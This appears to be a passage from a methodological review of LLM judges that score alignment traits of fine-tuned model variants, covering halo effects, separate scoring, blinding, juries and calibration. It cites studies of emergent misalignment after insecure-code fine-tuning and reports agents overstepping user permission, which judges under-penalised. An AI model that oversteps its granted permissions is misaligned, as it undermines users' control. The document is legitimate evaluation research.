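To validate the judge, the study had GPT-4.1-mini score 100 of the completions with the same prompt. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was .627, just below the conventional minimum of .667, and the two models' scores differed by 2.27 points on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave almost identical scores when it repeated the task, with a reliability of .977, so random variation in its scores explains little of the disagreement. GPT-4.1-mini also used the ends of the scale more often, giving 81% of the completions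 either a 0 or a 10, compared with 39% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The researchers chose about a third of these completions from each of the low, middle and high score ranges. This probably made agreement higher than on a typical set of completions, where scores vary less. It also means the sample can't show whether a second judge would find the same models misaligned. In this sample, both judges rated the variants trained on insecure code as more aligned than those trained on secure code, by 1.04 and 0.54 points. The researchers note that the sample mixes models that show emergent misalignment with models that don't.

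Even much higher agreement would not rule out a halo effect that both judges share, because a shared halo makes judges agree more. Suppose that honesty has a variance of 1 and that two judges each add independent noise with a variance of 1 to their honesty scores. Their scores correlate at .50 with each other and at .71 with true honesty. If both judges also react in the same way to violence, and this reaction has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to honesty, their scores correlate at .67 with each other but only .58 with true honesty.

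A judge's agreement with human raters has a similar limitation as evidence. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three researchers rated 150 answers for harmfulness without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. The judge agreed with them almost as well (.786) as they agreed with one another (.807). This is good evidence that the judge can score harmfulness, but the test covered only that trait.

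*Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* compared its judge with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and human labels on honesty and harmlessness, using 50 answers for each trait. It reports strong agreement, particularly for harmlessness. But if most of the harmful answers in such a sample are also dishonest, a judge that confuses the two traits can still agree well with people on both. Texts on which the two traits diverge, as in Li and Chaturvedi's work, would be a better test.

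A measure with known answers avoids part of the problem. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also tested its models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. After fine-tuning on insecure code, truthfulness fell significantly in 13 of the study's 23 combinations of model and random seed, and the judge's alignment score fell significantly in 7. Only 5 combinations showed both declines, and about 4 would do so by chance if the declines were unrelated. A model can give a false answer without being dishonest, and counting significant results is a coarse method. Still, this suggests that truthfulness and general alignment can change separately, which a judge with a strong halo effect might miss.

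### Six safety questions in one prompt

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges answer six yes-or-no questions about a response in one call. GPT-4o-mini had written the responses to 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as credit and hiring, and to 56 requests involving violence or other overt harm. The judges included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3. Their agreement on the English responses, again measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was:

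| Criterion | Advice and decisions | Overt harm |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | .19 | .78 |
| Explanation | .54 | .52 |
| Refusal | .40 | .90 |
| Warnings | .13 | .52 |
| Safety | −.04 | .60 |
| Cultural sensitivity | .19 | .03 |

For advice and decisions, the judges gave the same safety verdict in 74% of comparisons, but alpha was slightly below zero. Most judges called nearly everything safe, so they would often have agreed by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these responses unsafe, and a majority vote would have overruled it. It may have been following the prompt more closely than the others, since the prompt's examples of unsafe content include advice in regulated areas where bad guidance could do harm.

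Agreement on overt harm ranged from .03 to .90, so a single impression shared by all the judges can't have determined all six answers. But some of the criteria overlap. The prompt defines a complete refusal as unhelpful, so answers on refusal and helpfulness should be related even without a halo effect.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanations and found an error that is almost the reverse of a halo effect, in which the judge failed to use relevant evidence from one criterion when scoring another. In several cases, it mentioned a safety violation under helpfulness or warnings but still marked the response as safe.

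### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured the halo effect in alignment trait scores directly, by editing one trait in a transcript and rescoring the others. Ahlqvist and colleagues come closest, but they tested the accuracy of one score, not the relationships between scores.

A simpler first step would be to compare the correlations among Petri's criteria under joint and separate scoring. This would take fairly little compute, because Petri can rescore saved transcripts without running the conversations again. If separate scoring lowered the correlations without making the individual trait scores less accurate, joint scoring would be a likely source of some of the halo.

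## Trials of scoring each trait separately

Advice to score traits separately can mean telling the judge to keep the criteria apart, making one call per trait, using a rubric that names only one trait, or giving each trait to a different judge. Researchers can make one call per trait and still include every criterion in each prompt. They can also present one rubric at a time in a continuing conversation, which includes the earlier scores in the judge's context.

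| Method | Can the judge see its earlier scores? | Can it see the other criteria? | Can one judge's tastes affect every trait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint scoring, with an instruction to keep criteria apart | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One call per trait, all criteria in the prompt | No | Yes | Yes |
| One call per trait, single-trait rubric | No | No | Yes |
| A different judge for each trait, single-trait rubric | No | No | No |

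With all four methods, every trait score comes from the same transcript.

### Telling the judge to keep criteria apart

Hu and colleagues had the judge score each criterion in a separate call, but contradictions in a text still lowered its fluency score. Adding an instruction to rely only on the given criterion brought "only slight and unstable improvements".

They then tried splitting the work into steps. In one version, the judge first listed problems relevant to the criterion, then based its score on how serious they were. In another, it wrote a first evaluation, checked whether it had kept to the criterion, and revised it. Neither version had a generally significant effect. In the self-check, a judge that counts a false statement as a fluency problem will find nothing to correct.

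An instruction may work better when it names something specific to ignore. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' anchoring experiment, a warning to disregard prior scores stopped GPT-4.1's scores from following the number in the prompt. A judge can easily identify a prior score, but it is much harder for it to tell how much an insult affected its honesty score.

Hu and colleagues tested older judges. Newer judges often reason before they answer, and Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps in *Multi-Crit*. Each of the 425 items in their benchmark has an image, a question about it and two answers. Doctoral students chose the better answer on each of several criteria, such as completeness, clarity and factuality. In 315 items, they preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on another. A judge with a strong halo effect would tend to pick the same answer on every criterion.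 Trade-off sensitivity is the share of these 315 items in which the judge gives different verdicts on at least one pair of criteria where the human verdicts also differed.

InternVL3.5 is a useful test case because users can switch its reasoning on and off. With one criterion per call, reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter version's trade-off sensitivity from 44.7% to 62.1% on open-ended questions, and its accuracy from 59.1% to 61.0%. For the 38-billion-parameter version, trade-off sensitivity rose by only 2.4 points and accuracy fell by 0.3 points. Reasoning seems to help a weak judge tell criteria apart but may do little for a stronger one.

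### Separate calls and correlated scores

*LLM Judges as Raters* provides the most direct test of whether separate calls reduce halo. Six low-priced judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama models, scored 125 of the Portuguese essays with one call for each of the five competencies. Their median residual halo was .16, compared with .31 when they scored the competencies together on the same essays. Halo fell for five of the six judges.

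This result is encouraging, but the test was exploratory and came after the registered analysis. It did not include the Claude Sonnet or Opus judges. There are also no accuracy figures, so some of the drop could come from noisier scores.

Random variation between calls could also explain part of the drop. The judges ran at a setting that makes their replies vary, so a judge might score the same essay slightly higher on a second reading. In a joint call, that chance increase raises all five scores together, whereas in five separate calls the variation is independent and adds nothing to the correlation. In the main data, variation between repeated calls made up about a third of the variance in the gap between a judge's total for an essay and the total predicted from the essay's quality and the judge's severity, so it could account for a good part of the drop, though probably not all of it.

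Scoring each trait separately removes chance variation shared across traits, which helps anyone interpreting one essay's profile of scores. It helps much less when a researcher averages scores across 200 transcripts per model variant, because the judge's random leniency then averages out whether traits are scored together or separately. Halving the halo on single essays may therefore overstate how much separate scoring helps when comparing variants.

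Feuer and colleagues also compared the two methods on Arena-Hard Auto, with correctness, conciseness and style as the criteria. Scoring one criterion at a time changed the models' absolute scores greatly but left their ranking largely the same. They conclude that joint scoring did not cause the problems they had found, including the very high correlations between criteria.

That conclusion is reasonable for whole models, because if each criterion ranks the models in nearly the same order as before, the rankings on different criteria must still resemble one another. However, the models differ so widely in ability that their rankings would stay stable whether or not the judge confused the criteria. The result also doesn't show how joint scoring affects the scores of single answers. Because joint and separate scores can differ so much in level, a researcher shouldn't mix them in one comparison.

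### Separate calls and accuracy

Scoring each trait in a separate call has not made judges consistently more accurate, but one item from the benchmark by Xiong and colleagues shows how it can help. The question asks for a man's age within a single ten-year bracket and a description of his hair. One answer says he is in his 30s but adds a remark about "period attire". The other says "late 30s to early 40s", which spans two brackets. People preferred the first answer on completeness and the second on factuality.

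When OpenAI's o4-mini judged completeness and factuality in separate calls, it agreed with people on both. In a joint call, it preferred the first answer on both. One of its reasons under factuality was that the second answer's age range broke the user's instructions, a fault it had already counted under completeness.

Xiong and colleagues compared the two methods with four judges, on open-ended questions and on reasoning problems. Accuracy is the average share of verdicts on single criteria that match human verdicts.

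| Judge and task | Trade-off sensitivity, separate | Trade-off sensitivity, joint | Accuracy, separate | Accuracy, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, open-ended | 66.0% | 38.8% | 69.6% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning | 84.4% | 58.7% | 69.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5, open-ended | 62.6% | 60.7% | 68.5% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 78.9% | 82.6% | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| o4-mini, open-ended | 64.6% | 58.7% | 69.7% | 68.8% |
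| o4-mini, reasoning | 83.5% | 77.1% | 80.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, open-ended | 66.5% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 75.9% | 56.9% | 73.1% | 71.0% |

Joint scoring lowered trade-off sensitivity in seven of the eight cases, even though the joint prompt included an instruction not to let the verdict on one criterion influence another. It lowered accuracy in only five. GPT-5 was more accurate with joint scoring on both tasks, perhaps because having all the definitions in the prompt helped it match each fault to the right criterion.

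Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on open-ended questions show why correlation and accuracy should be measured separately. When it scored criteria together, it gave different verdicts on conflicting criteria less often than when it scored them in separate calls, but it got both verdicts right for more of the conflicting pairs (41.1%, compared with 37.9%). Some of the extra differences in the separate calls must have been wrong.

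*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested newer judges, namely GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They scored about 5,000 combinations of text and criterion, from sources that included essays, dialogues, chemistry answers and health advice. These are the differences in accuracy, in percentage points, with a positive number meaning that joint scoring was more accurate:

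| Judge | All texts | Without the learner essays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 | +1.2 |

The small advantage of joint scoring for Luna and Gemini came from one set of essays by English learners, which all three judges scored much too low. On those essays, Gemini's scores were 0.77 levels below the human scores with separate calls and 0.67 below with joint calls, so part of its gain came from scoring less severely. Without those essays, none of the differences is clearly distinguishable from zero.

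Luna nevertheless gave a different verdict on 24.3% of the combinations when it switched from separate to joint scoring. Repeating identical joint requests on a sample changed 13.8% of verdicts, so chance explains only some of these changes. An unannounced model update could also have contributed, since the joint runs came eight days after the separate ones. These results give little reason to expect separate calls to improve accuracy, but accuracy alone can't show whether separate calls made the scores for different criteria less alike.

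*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, found that breaking a rubric into smaller criteria did consistently worse than simpler methods. The study compared five grading methods, using five language models, on essays, two sets of biology tasks and attempts to make models produce harmful content. A single rubric did best, with an average error 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of the baseline graders.

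But Dev and colleagues wanted one accurate grade per answer. A halo effect does an overall grade little harm and can even improve it, as in the earlier worked example. Their result is a good reason not to split a rubric when only the total matters, but it doesn't show that a researcher who needs distinct scores for honesty and harmlessness should ask for both at once.

Evidence from alignment transcripts is limited but more favorable to separate calls. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' test, scoring evaluation awareness by itself brought both judges' scores closer to human ratings.

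### Why a halo survives separate calls

Scoring each trait in a separate call prevents the judge from seeing its earlier scores, but the judge still reads the same transcript and can form the same impression of it each time. The spillover that Hu and colleagues measured occurred in separate calls.

Suppose that honesty, H, and helpfulness, P, are independent, each with variance 1, and that a judge adds a quarter of its general impression, H + P, to each score. In a joint call it scores honesty first, and a quarter of that score also carries over to helpfulness:

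honesty score = 1.25H + 0.25P

helpfulness score, separate call = 0.25H + 1.25P

helpfulness score, joint call = 0.56H + 1.31P

The two scores correlate at .57 with joint scoring and .38 with separate calls.

The results from Xiong and colleagues suggest that something like this happens in practice. Take an item with three criteria on which people prefer answer A twice and answer B once. A judge misses the conflict only if it picks the same answer all three times. If it is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability of this is

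(0.7² × 0.3) + (0.3² × 0.7) = 0.21

so it should notice the conflict in 79% of such items. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time on open-ended questions, but with separate calls it noticed only 66% of the conflicts. On reasoning problems, where its accuracy was almost the same, it noticed 84%. The 79% is only a rough standard, because items differ in their number of criteria. Still, GPT-4o's verdicts seem to have been linked on open-ended questions, where the criteria leave more room for interpretation. A halo effect could cause this, and so could overlapping definitions.

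The order of the transcript and the criterion in the prompt may also matter. Most judges process text from left to right, so their computation at each word depends only on that word and the ones before it. If the transcript comes first, the judge processes it the same way in every call, whichever trait is being scored. If the criterion comes first, the trait can affect how the judge processes the transcript. Putting the criterion first might therefore weaken the halo, and this would be easy to test by swapping the order and keeping everything else the same.

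### Rubrics that name only one trait

In these comparisons, the separate prompt usually removes both the earlier scores and the other criteria, so it is hard to tell which change helps. Separating the two requires a third condition where the judge sees every criterion but gives only one score. Hu and colleagues tested something close to this by adding the definitions of other criteria to their separate prompts, and the addition had no generally significant effect. This weakly suggests that hiding earlier scores matters more than hiding other criteria.

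A rubric can also name one trait but measure several. If its definition of honesty penalizes reckless behavior, a reckless but truthful answer will get a low honesty score even when the judge scores each trait in a separate call. To fix this, the researcher has to rewrite the definition.

The opposite mistake is to shorten the rubric to just the trait's name. In Hu and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5's scores for different criteria became more alike as the definitions became less detailed. But even a full definition has a limited effect, as both the spillover in that study and Alloula and colleagues' tests of changed safety policies showed.

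### A different judge for each trait

Using a different judge for each trait removes correlations that come from one judge's tastes, but not those that come from impressions the judges share. Lai and colleagues' study of student writing suggests that this helps with human raters. The evidence for model judges is indirect. *LLM Judges as Raters*, Xiong and colleagues and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* all used several judges, but every judge scored every criterion in their comparisons of joint and separate scoring.

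Results on shared errors suggest the benefit would be limited. The three language models in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* repeated almost all the classifier Jev's confident errors, whether they used separate or joint calls. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of these errors. When the study replaced Jev with a classifier from a different company, the language models still repeated 86.5% of its confident errors, against the 47.9% expected if errors were independent. These figures concern errors on the same criterion, so they don't measure halo directly. But judges that misread a text in the same way probably also share many impressions of it.

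Changing judges can also lower a correlation for the wrong reason. If the new helpfulness judge is noisier than the old one, its scores will correlate less with honesty even if the halo is just as strong. A fairer test has two judges, A and B, score both traits of the same transcripts in separate calls. The researcher then compares two averages:

- Same judge: the correlation between A's honesty and A's helpfulness scores, and between B's honesty and B's helpfulness scores.
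- Different judges: the correlation between A's honesty and B's helpfulness scores, and between B's honesty and A's helpfulness scores.

The same four sets of scores go into both averages, so noise lowers them about equally. If the same-judge average is higher, the difference estimates how much each judge's own preferences add, which using a different judge for each trait would remove. If the averages are equal, using different judges doesn't help. The correlation between different judges can still include a halo effect that both judges share.

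*LLM Judges as Raters* released the scores its twelve judges gave for five competencies, so anyone could make this comparison for essays without paying for new calls. But each judge scored the competencies together in one call, so the comparison would show only what using different judges adds to joint scoring.

### The cost in calls

Suppose a researcher has 50 model variants, 200 transcripts from each and 6 traits to score, which makes 10,000 transcripts.

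| Design | Calls |
|---|---|
| One judge, joint scoring | 10,000 |
| One judge, joint scoring in two criterion orders | 20,000 |
| One judge, one call per trait | 60,000 |
| Six judges, one trait each | 60,000 |
| Six judges, each scoring all six traits in separate calls | 360,000 |

A researcher who scores each trait in a separate call can use a different judge for each trait without making more calls. The price will depend on the judges chosen.

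The cost of scoring each trait separately is modest for short texts. The 110,571 calls in *LLM Judges as Raters* cost about $460, or 0.4 cents each. At that rate, joint scoring would cost about $42, separate calls $250 and the largest design $1,500. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, separate scoring took about five times as many requests as joint scoring but cost only 1.8 times as much with GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

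Alignment transcripts can be far longer than essays, and the judge has to read the whole transcript in every call. Suppose a judge scores 10,000 transcripts on six criteria, with 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) in each transcript and 500 in each criterion. Scoring all six criteria in one call takes 23,000 input tokens per transcript, or 230 million in total. Scoring each criterion in a separate call takes 123,000 per transcript, or 1.23 billion in total, which is more than five times as many.

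Some providers give a discount when several calls begin with the same text. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, six separate calls per transcript cost as much as 33,000 full-price input tokens, only 43% more than joint scoring. But to get this discount, the researcher has to put the transcript before the criterion, so the criterion can't affect how the judge processes the transcript.

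The researcher can use fewer calls by scoring every transcript jointly, then scoring a random 20 transcripts per variant again with a separate call for each trait. This takes 10,000 + (50 × 20 × 6) = 16,000 calls and gives 1,000 transcripts with both kinds of score. The standard error of a correlation near .3 would be about .03, small enough to detect a drop like the one from .31 to .16. The researcher should also have people score some of these transcripts, preferably ones where the two methods disagree, to find out which scores are more accurate. If the separate scores are better, scoring the remaining transcripts that way takes another 54,000 calls.

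## Hiding cues from the judge, pooling judges and adjusting scores

Even when a judge scores each trait in a separate call, cues such as the judged model's name or a note about its training may push all the scores in the same direction. Researchers can hide these cues (blinding), combine scores from several judges, or adjust the scores afterwards. These methods reduce a spurious correlation between traits only if they remove an influence shared by the trait scores.

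### The model's name

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 judged 30 short blog posts that the same three models had written. The posts were shown with no author names, the true names or false ones. The name "Claude" raised scores and the name "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the post. Gemini gave its own posts 45% of its votes for best post when names were hidden, but only 11% when the true names were shown. Quality ratings changed by up to 12 percentage points. Informativeness ratings changed most, and conciseness ratings hardly changed. The posts covered only ten topics, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

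A well-known name may carry some information about quality, so Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used only the labels "your own selection" and "another language model". Ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored sets of 20 story elements that models had picked from a fixed list, so the sets had no writing style to recognize. On a 7-point scale, the "own" label raised originality by .53, coherence by .29 and the other two scores by .57 and .32. Which model had actually picked the elements had no detectable effect on the scores.

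Effects of this size could make scores for different traits correlate. Suppose originality and coherence are independent across a group of models, each trait has a standard deviation of 0.3, and half of the models carry each label. The label alone would then produce a correlation of .29 between the two scores.

The "own" label may not work through a general good impression, though. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, the label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered those for feasibility. Perhaps the judges treated proposals labelled as their own as bolder and therefore harder to carry out. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested labels that described the author as an expert, a human, a language model or unknown, and according to Chae and colleagues, judges favored them in that order.

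Hiding the model's name from the judge has almost no downside, because a name isn't evidence of what a transcript contains. But the judge still sees the text, and Ansari and colleagues' judges favored their own answers about as much without names as with them. In a study of fine-tuned variants, the base model's name is the same for every variant, so it can't make trait scores rise and fall together across variants, though a label that distinguishes the variants could.

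### The fine-tuning and earlier scores

No one appears to have tested whether hiding from the judge how a variant was fine-tuned changes the variant's trait scores. A phrase like "trained on insecure code" in a prompt or file name may prime the judge to find bad behavior and mark the variant down on every trait.

The closest evidence comes from *Context Over Content* (2026), which told three judges what their verdicts could lead to. The judges became more lenient when the model might face retraining or decommissioning. The largest change came when the prompt tied the verdict to deployment, with DeepSeek-R1 marking 23.3% of incorrect answers as unsafe, down from 33.1%. The researchers had expected that prompt to make judges stricter, so a researcher probably can't correct for background information by guessing its effect.

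Replacing variant names with random codes is easy and removes nothing the judge needs. It can't hide every cue, because a model trained on insecure code may write insecure code in answer to an unrelated question. Earlier scores should also stay out of the prompt. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, they caused a drop that a warning to ignore them didn't undo.

### Parts of the transcript

In the invented expenses example, a researcher could delete the insult before asking for an honesty score. The researcher would first have to decide that the insult is irrelevant to honesty, and that judgment can be wrong. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) removed a transcript from its judge's input because the rubric never referred to it, and agreement with hand grading fell from 94% to 90%. The drop is only about four of the 93 graded answers, but removing the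 transcript didn't improve agreement.

A more thorough method is to have one call extract the relevant evidence and another call judge only the extract. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, tested this on 1,500 pairs of answers for which human preferences were available. The figures show how often each judge agreed with people:

| What the judge sees when it decides | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
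|---|---|---|
| Both answers | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| Both answers, with instructions to identify criteria and evidence before deciding | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Only evidence extracted from the two answers together | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Only separate assessments of each answer | 67.3% | 69.2% |

Judging extracted evidence also made the verdict depend more on answer order. When the answers swapped places, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 18.9% of its verdicts if it saw only the extracts, compared with 10.9% if it saw both answers. For GPT-5, the rates were 15.9% and 8.3%. The extracts probably left out details that mattered.

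The loss might be smaller for a single trait. Singh's judges had to decide which answer was better overall, and almost anything in an answer can bear on that. FactScore, which checks a summary one fact at a time, showed almost no halo effect in Li and Chaturvedi's tests, so extraction can work when the trait can be split into separate claims. Honesty can be split this way only partly, because a model can deceive by leaving something out, and an omission won't appear in a list of quotations. The extracting model also reads the whole transcript, so a violent passage could affect which evidence it picks.

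In Singh's test, asking the judge for evidence while leaving the transcript visible had no clear effect on agreement. There is little reason to expect this to remove a halo, because the judge still sees every cue, but it lets a reader check whether the cited evidence concerns the right trait.

### Rewriting answers into a common style

There is a good case for removing differences in formatting. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), people preferred the answer with markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) in 57% of pairs, while four of the five judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The study recommends either standardizing the format or telling judges to ignore it. But in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, a similar instruction not to reward long answers lowered the judge's agreement with hand grading from 92% to 89%, because the judge began to treat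 length as a sign of correctness.

Rewriting the wording as well as the format has had mixed results. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, studied cases where a judge compared its own wrong answer with another model's correct one. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to choose it. But when the judge paraphrased the other answer, so that both were in its own style, its preference for its own wrong answer became stronger. They attribute this to the judge picking the answer it agrees with once style no longer distinguishes the two.

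Some scoring errors aren't caused by style. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) rewrote 72 student solutions to mathematics problems in a standard format after a judge had misscored each by at least two points. The judge still misscored 64 of them by at least two points.

Rewriting can also destroy evidence. In the expenses example, the model says it read a blurred entry as a 9 and could be wrong. A rewriter that shortens this to "the last entry is a 9" removes an important reason for the high honesty score. It might also turn a threat into a polite warning. Since the rewriter is usually a language model, its impression of an answer may influence what it keeps.

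Rewriting is therefore better as a check on a sample than as the standard procedure. It suits traits whose definitions exclude tone, and someone should confirm that the rewrite keeps every claim and caveat. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) proposes an alternative for judging scientific ideas, in which the judge reads the original text along with a description of its style and guidance on avoiding bias. This keeps the tone visible, but it depends on the judge following the guidance.

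### What a jury cancels

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant formed three juries from their 11 safety judges, each deciding by majority vote. One contained the larger model from each family and another the smaller ones. The third contained Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, chosen because they agreed well with people or resisted the artifacts, and because their biases might balance.

This hand-picked jury was the least sensitive of the three to artifacts, and much less sensitive than single judges generally were. All three juries agreed with people about as well as the best single judges did. But the hand-picked jury still reacted to apologies and to answer order, apparently because most or all of its jurors shared each bias. Tested separately, all three jurors favored apologies at least slightly, so none could offset the others. Llama and Command R Plus both favored the first answer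 and could outvote Claude, which favored the second. The researchers also seem to have chosen the jurors using the same data they tested the jury on, so the improvement might be smaller on new data.

Averaging scores has the same limitation. Suppose honesty and helpfulness are independent, each with variance 1. Each judge adds to both scores an impression that all judges share, with variance 0.5, and a separate impression of its own, also with variance 0.5. Averaging *n* judges leaves the shared part at 0.5 but reduces the separate part to 0.5/*n*. The correlation between the two averaged scores is

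(0.5 + 0.5/*n*) / (1.5 + 0.5/*n*)

| Judges | Spurious correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | .50 |
| 3 | .40 |
| 9 | .36 |
| Unlimited | .33 |

A jury might not lower the correlation if the scores are noisy. If every score also contains independent noise with variance 1, the correlation in this example is .33 for any number of judges, because averaging removes the noise along with the separate impressions.

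Strong judges seem to make many of the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs in a general benchmark, but their errors correlated at .56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding five small open-weight judges to a group of six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. That mixed jury was still slightly less accurate than the three leading judges from different companies, at 91.5% against 93.3%, but did better on a set of safety comparisons. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best single judge roughly matched the jury of nine on one test of inference and beat it on two others.

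One recent study suggests that averaging judges' scores may not keep traits separate. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, tested AI agents that start work without being asked, and averaged the scores of two judges. The judges' ratings of users' trust correlated at .70 with the agents' task capability. A behavioral measure of whether the agent acted as independently as the user wanted correlated with capability at only .34. Some of that gap is justified, because the trust ratings included technical competence. But the judges apparently penalized agents less than people do for overstepping their permission. In a separate study with 30 people, trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale after an agent did this, even though its work was correct.

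More sophisticated ways of combining scores need outside information too. *CARE* (2026) tries to separate true quality from other influences that several judges share, using only their scores. One version treats the dominant pattern in the scores as quality, which would fail if the judges responded more strongly to polish than to quality. *VoirDire* (2026) argues that scores alone can't show which shared pattern reflects quality. It uses pairs of texts that differ in a superficial feature to learn what to discount, and reduces average error by up to 26.8% compared with existing methods. The same idea might work against a halo effect if the paired texts differed in another trait, such as courtesy.

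### Adjusting for length and style

Statistical control for length estimates how much a score rises with length and subtracts that amount. In Ansari and colleagues' data, an answer twice as long scored 0.59 points higher per criterion. If half of a group of variants wrote answers twice as long as the others, and honesty and helpfulness were independent with standard deviations of 0.3, the length bonus would make the two scores correlate at .49. Subtracting 0.59 from both scores of the variants with longer answers would return the correlation to 0.

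Subtracting the length bonus is right only if the longer answers didn't deserve it. If careful variants write longer answers and are also more honest, the subtraction removes a real difference. Critics raised the same objection to partialling out an overall score. It would be safer to estimate the bonus from texts with the same content at two lengths than from the variants' own answers. The same applies to warmth or formatting. This method is well understood in general, but its effect on correlations between alignment traits seems to be untested.

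### Calibrating against human scores

*LLM Judges as Raters* tested several ways to bring judges' essay scores into line with human scores. The simplest is a mean offset. If a judge scores 100 essays an average of 60 points lower than people did, the researcher adds 60 points to all its later scores. These are the average errors on other essays, on a scale from 0 to 1,000:

| Calibration | Human-scored essays used | Error |
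|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Mean offset | 10 | 167 |
| Mean offset | 30 | 162 |
| Mean offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating, which also adjusts the spread | 100 | 154 |
| Matching the whole distribution of scores | 100 | 178 |

This improvement is worthwhile for anyone who needs the scores themselves, and ten essays are enough to get most of it. Adding a constant doesn't change the correlations between traits, though, because a correlation depends on how far each score lies from the average, and the average moves by the same amount as the scores. If three variants score 2, 3 and 4 for honesty, adding 0.5 to each leaves them at −1, 0 and +1 from their mean. Linear equating doesn't change the correlation either, since it multiplies all of those distances by the same factor.

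An offset does help when different judges, or versions of one judge, score different variants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the judge were updated like that halfway through a study, the later variants would look worse on every trait. Calibrating each version on 100 essays almost eliminated the gap. For four of the five version changes tested, rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect the change.

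Calibration can correct a halo effect only if it uses more than one of the judge's scores at a time. Human honesty scores could serve as the independent measure in the suppressor regression described earlier, and the judge's helpfulness score could take the place of its overall impression. This works only if the human scores are free of halo, because the regression would preserve any halo that people share with the judge. Noise in the judge's scores would also distort the weights. No one appears to have tried this regression with alignment traits.

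### A protocol for comparing variants

The steps below are for a researcher who wants to know whether two traits vary together across fine-tuned variants of a model.

| Step | Tested or only reasoned |
|---|---|
| Define each trait without reference to the others, then check that changing the definition changes the scores. | Tested for safety verdicts; reasoned for other traits. |
| Give variants random codes, and keep authorship labels, training details, consequences and earlier scores out of the prompt. | Tested for authorship labels, consequences and earlier scores; reasoned for training details. |
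| Use one judge version for all variants, and a fresh conversation for every transcript. | Tested: version changes and earlier verdicts both shift scores. |
| Score each trait in a separate call that includes the whole transcript. | Tested on essays, where separate calls halved residual halo; reasoned for alignment traits. |
| Choose judges from outside the variants' model family, and compare same-judge with different-judge correlations. | Reasoned, from tests of self-preference and shared errors. |
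| Edit one trait in a sample of transcripts and rescore the others. | Tested on summaries and other short texts; reasoned for alignment traits. |
| Rewrite a sample in a common style and see whether the correlations change. | Reasoned; tests of rewriting measured other things. |
| Have people score about 100 transcripts, including many where the traits diverge. | Tested for correcting severity; reasoned for correcting halo. |
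| Measure at least one trait without a judge, for example with questions that have known answers. | Reasoned, with some support from the behavioral measure of trust. |

The editing step also gives a rough estimate of how much of a difference between variants comes from the halo effect. Suppose that adding a threat to an otherwise unchanged answer lowers its honesty score by 0.5 points. If 30% of one variant's answers contain threats and 10% of another's do, the halo effect should lower the first variant's average honesty score by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 points relative to the second. That would account for most of an observed gap of 0.12 points, but only about a sixth of a gap of 0.6. This estimate assumes that naturally occurring threats affect the judge as much as those added by editing, which the researcher can check by having people score honesty in some of the naturally threatening answers.
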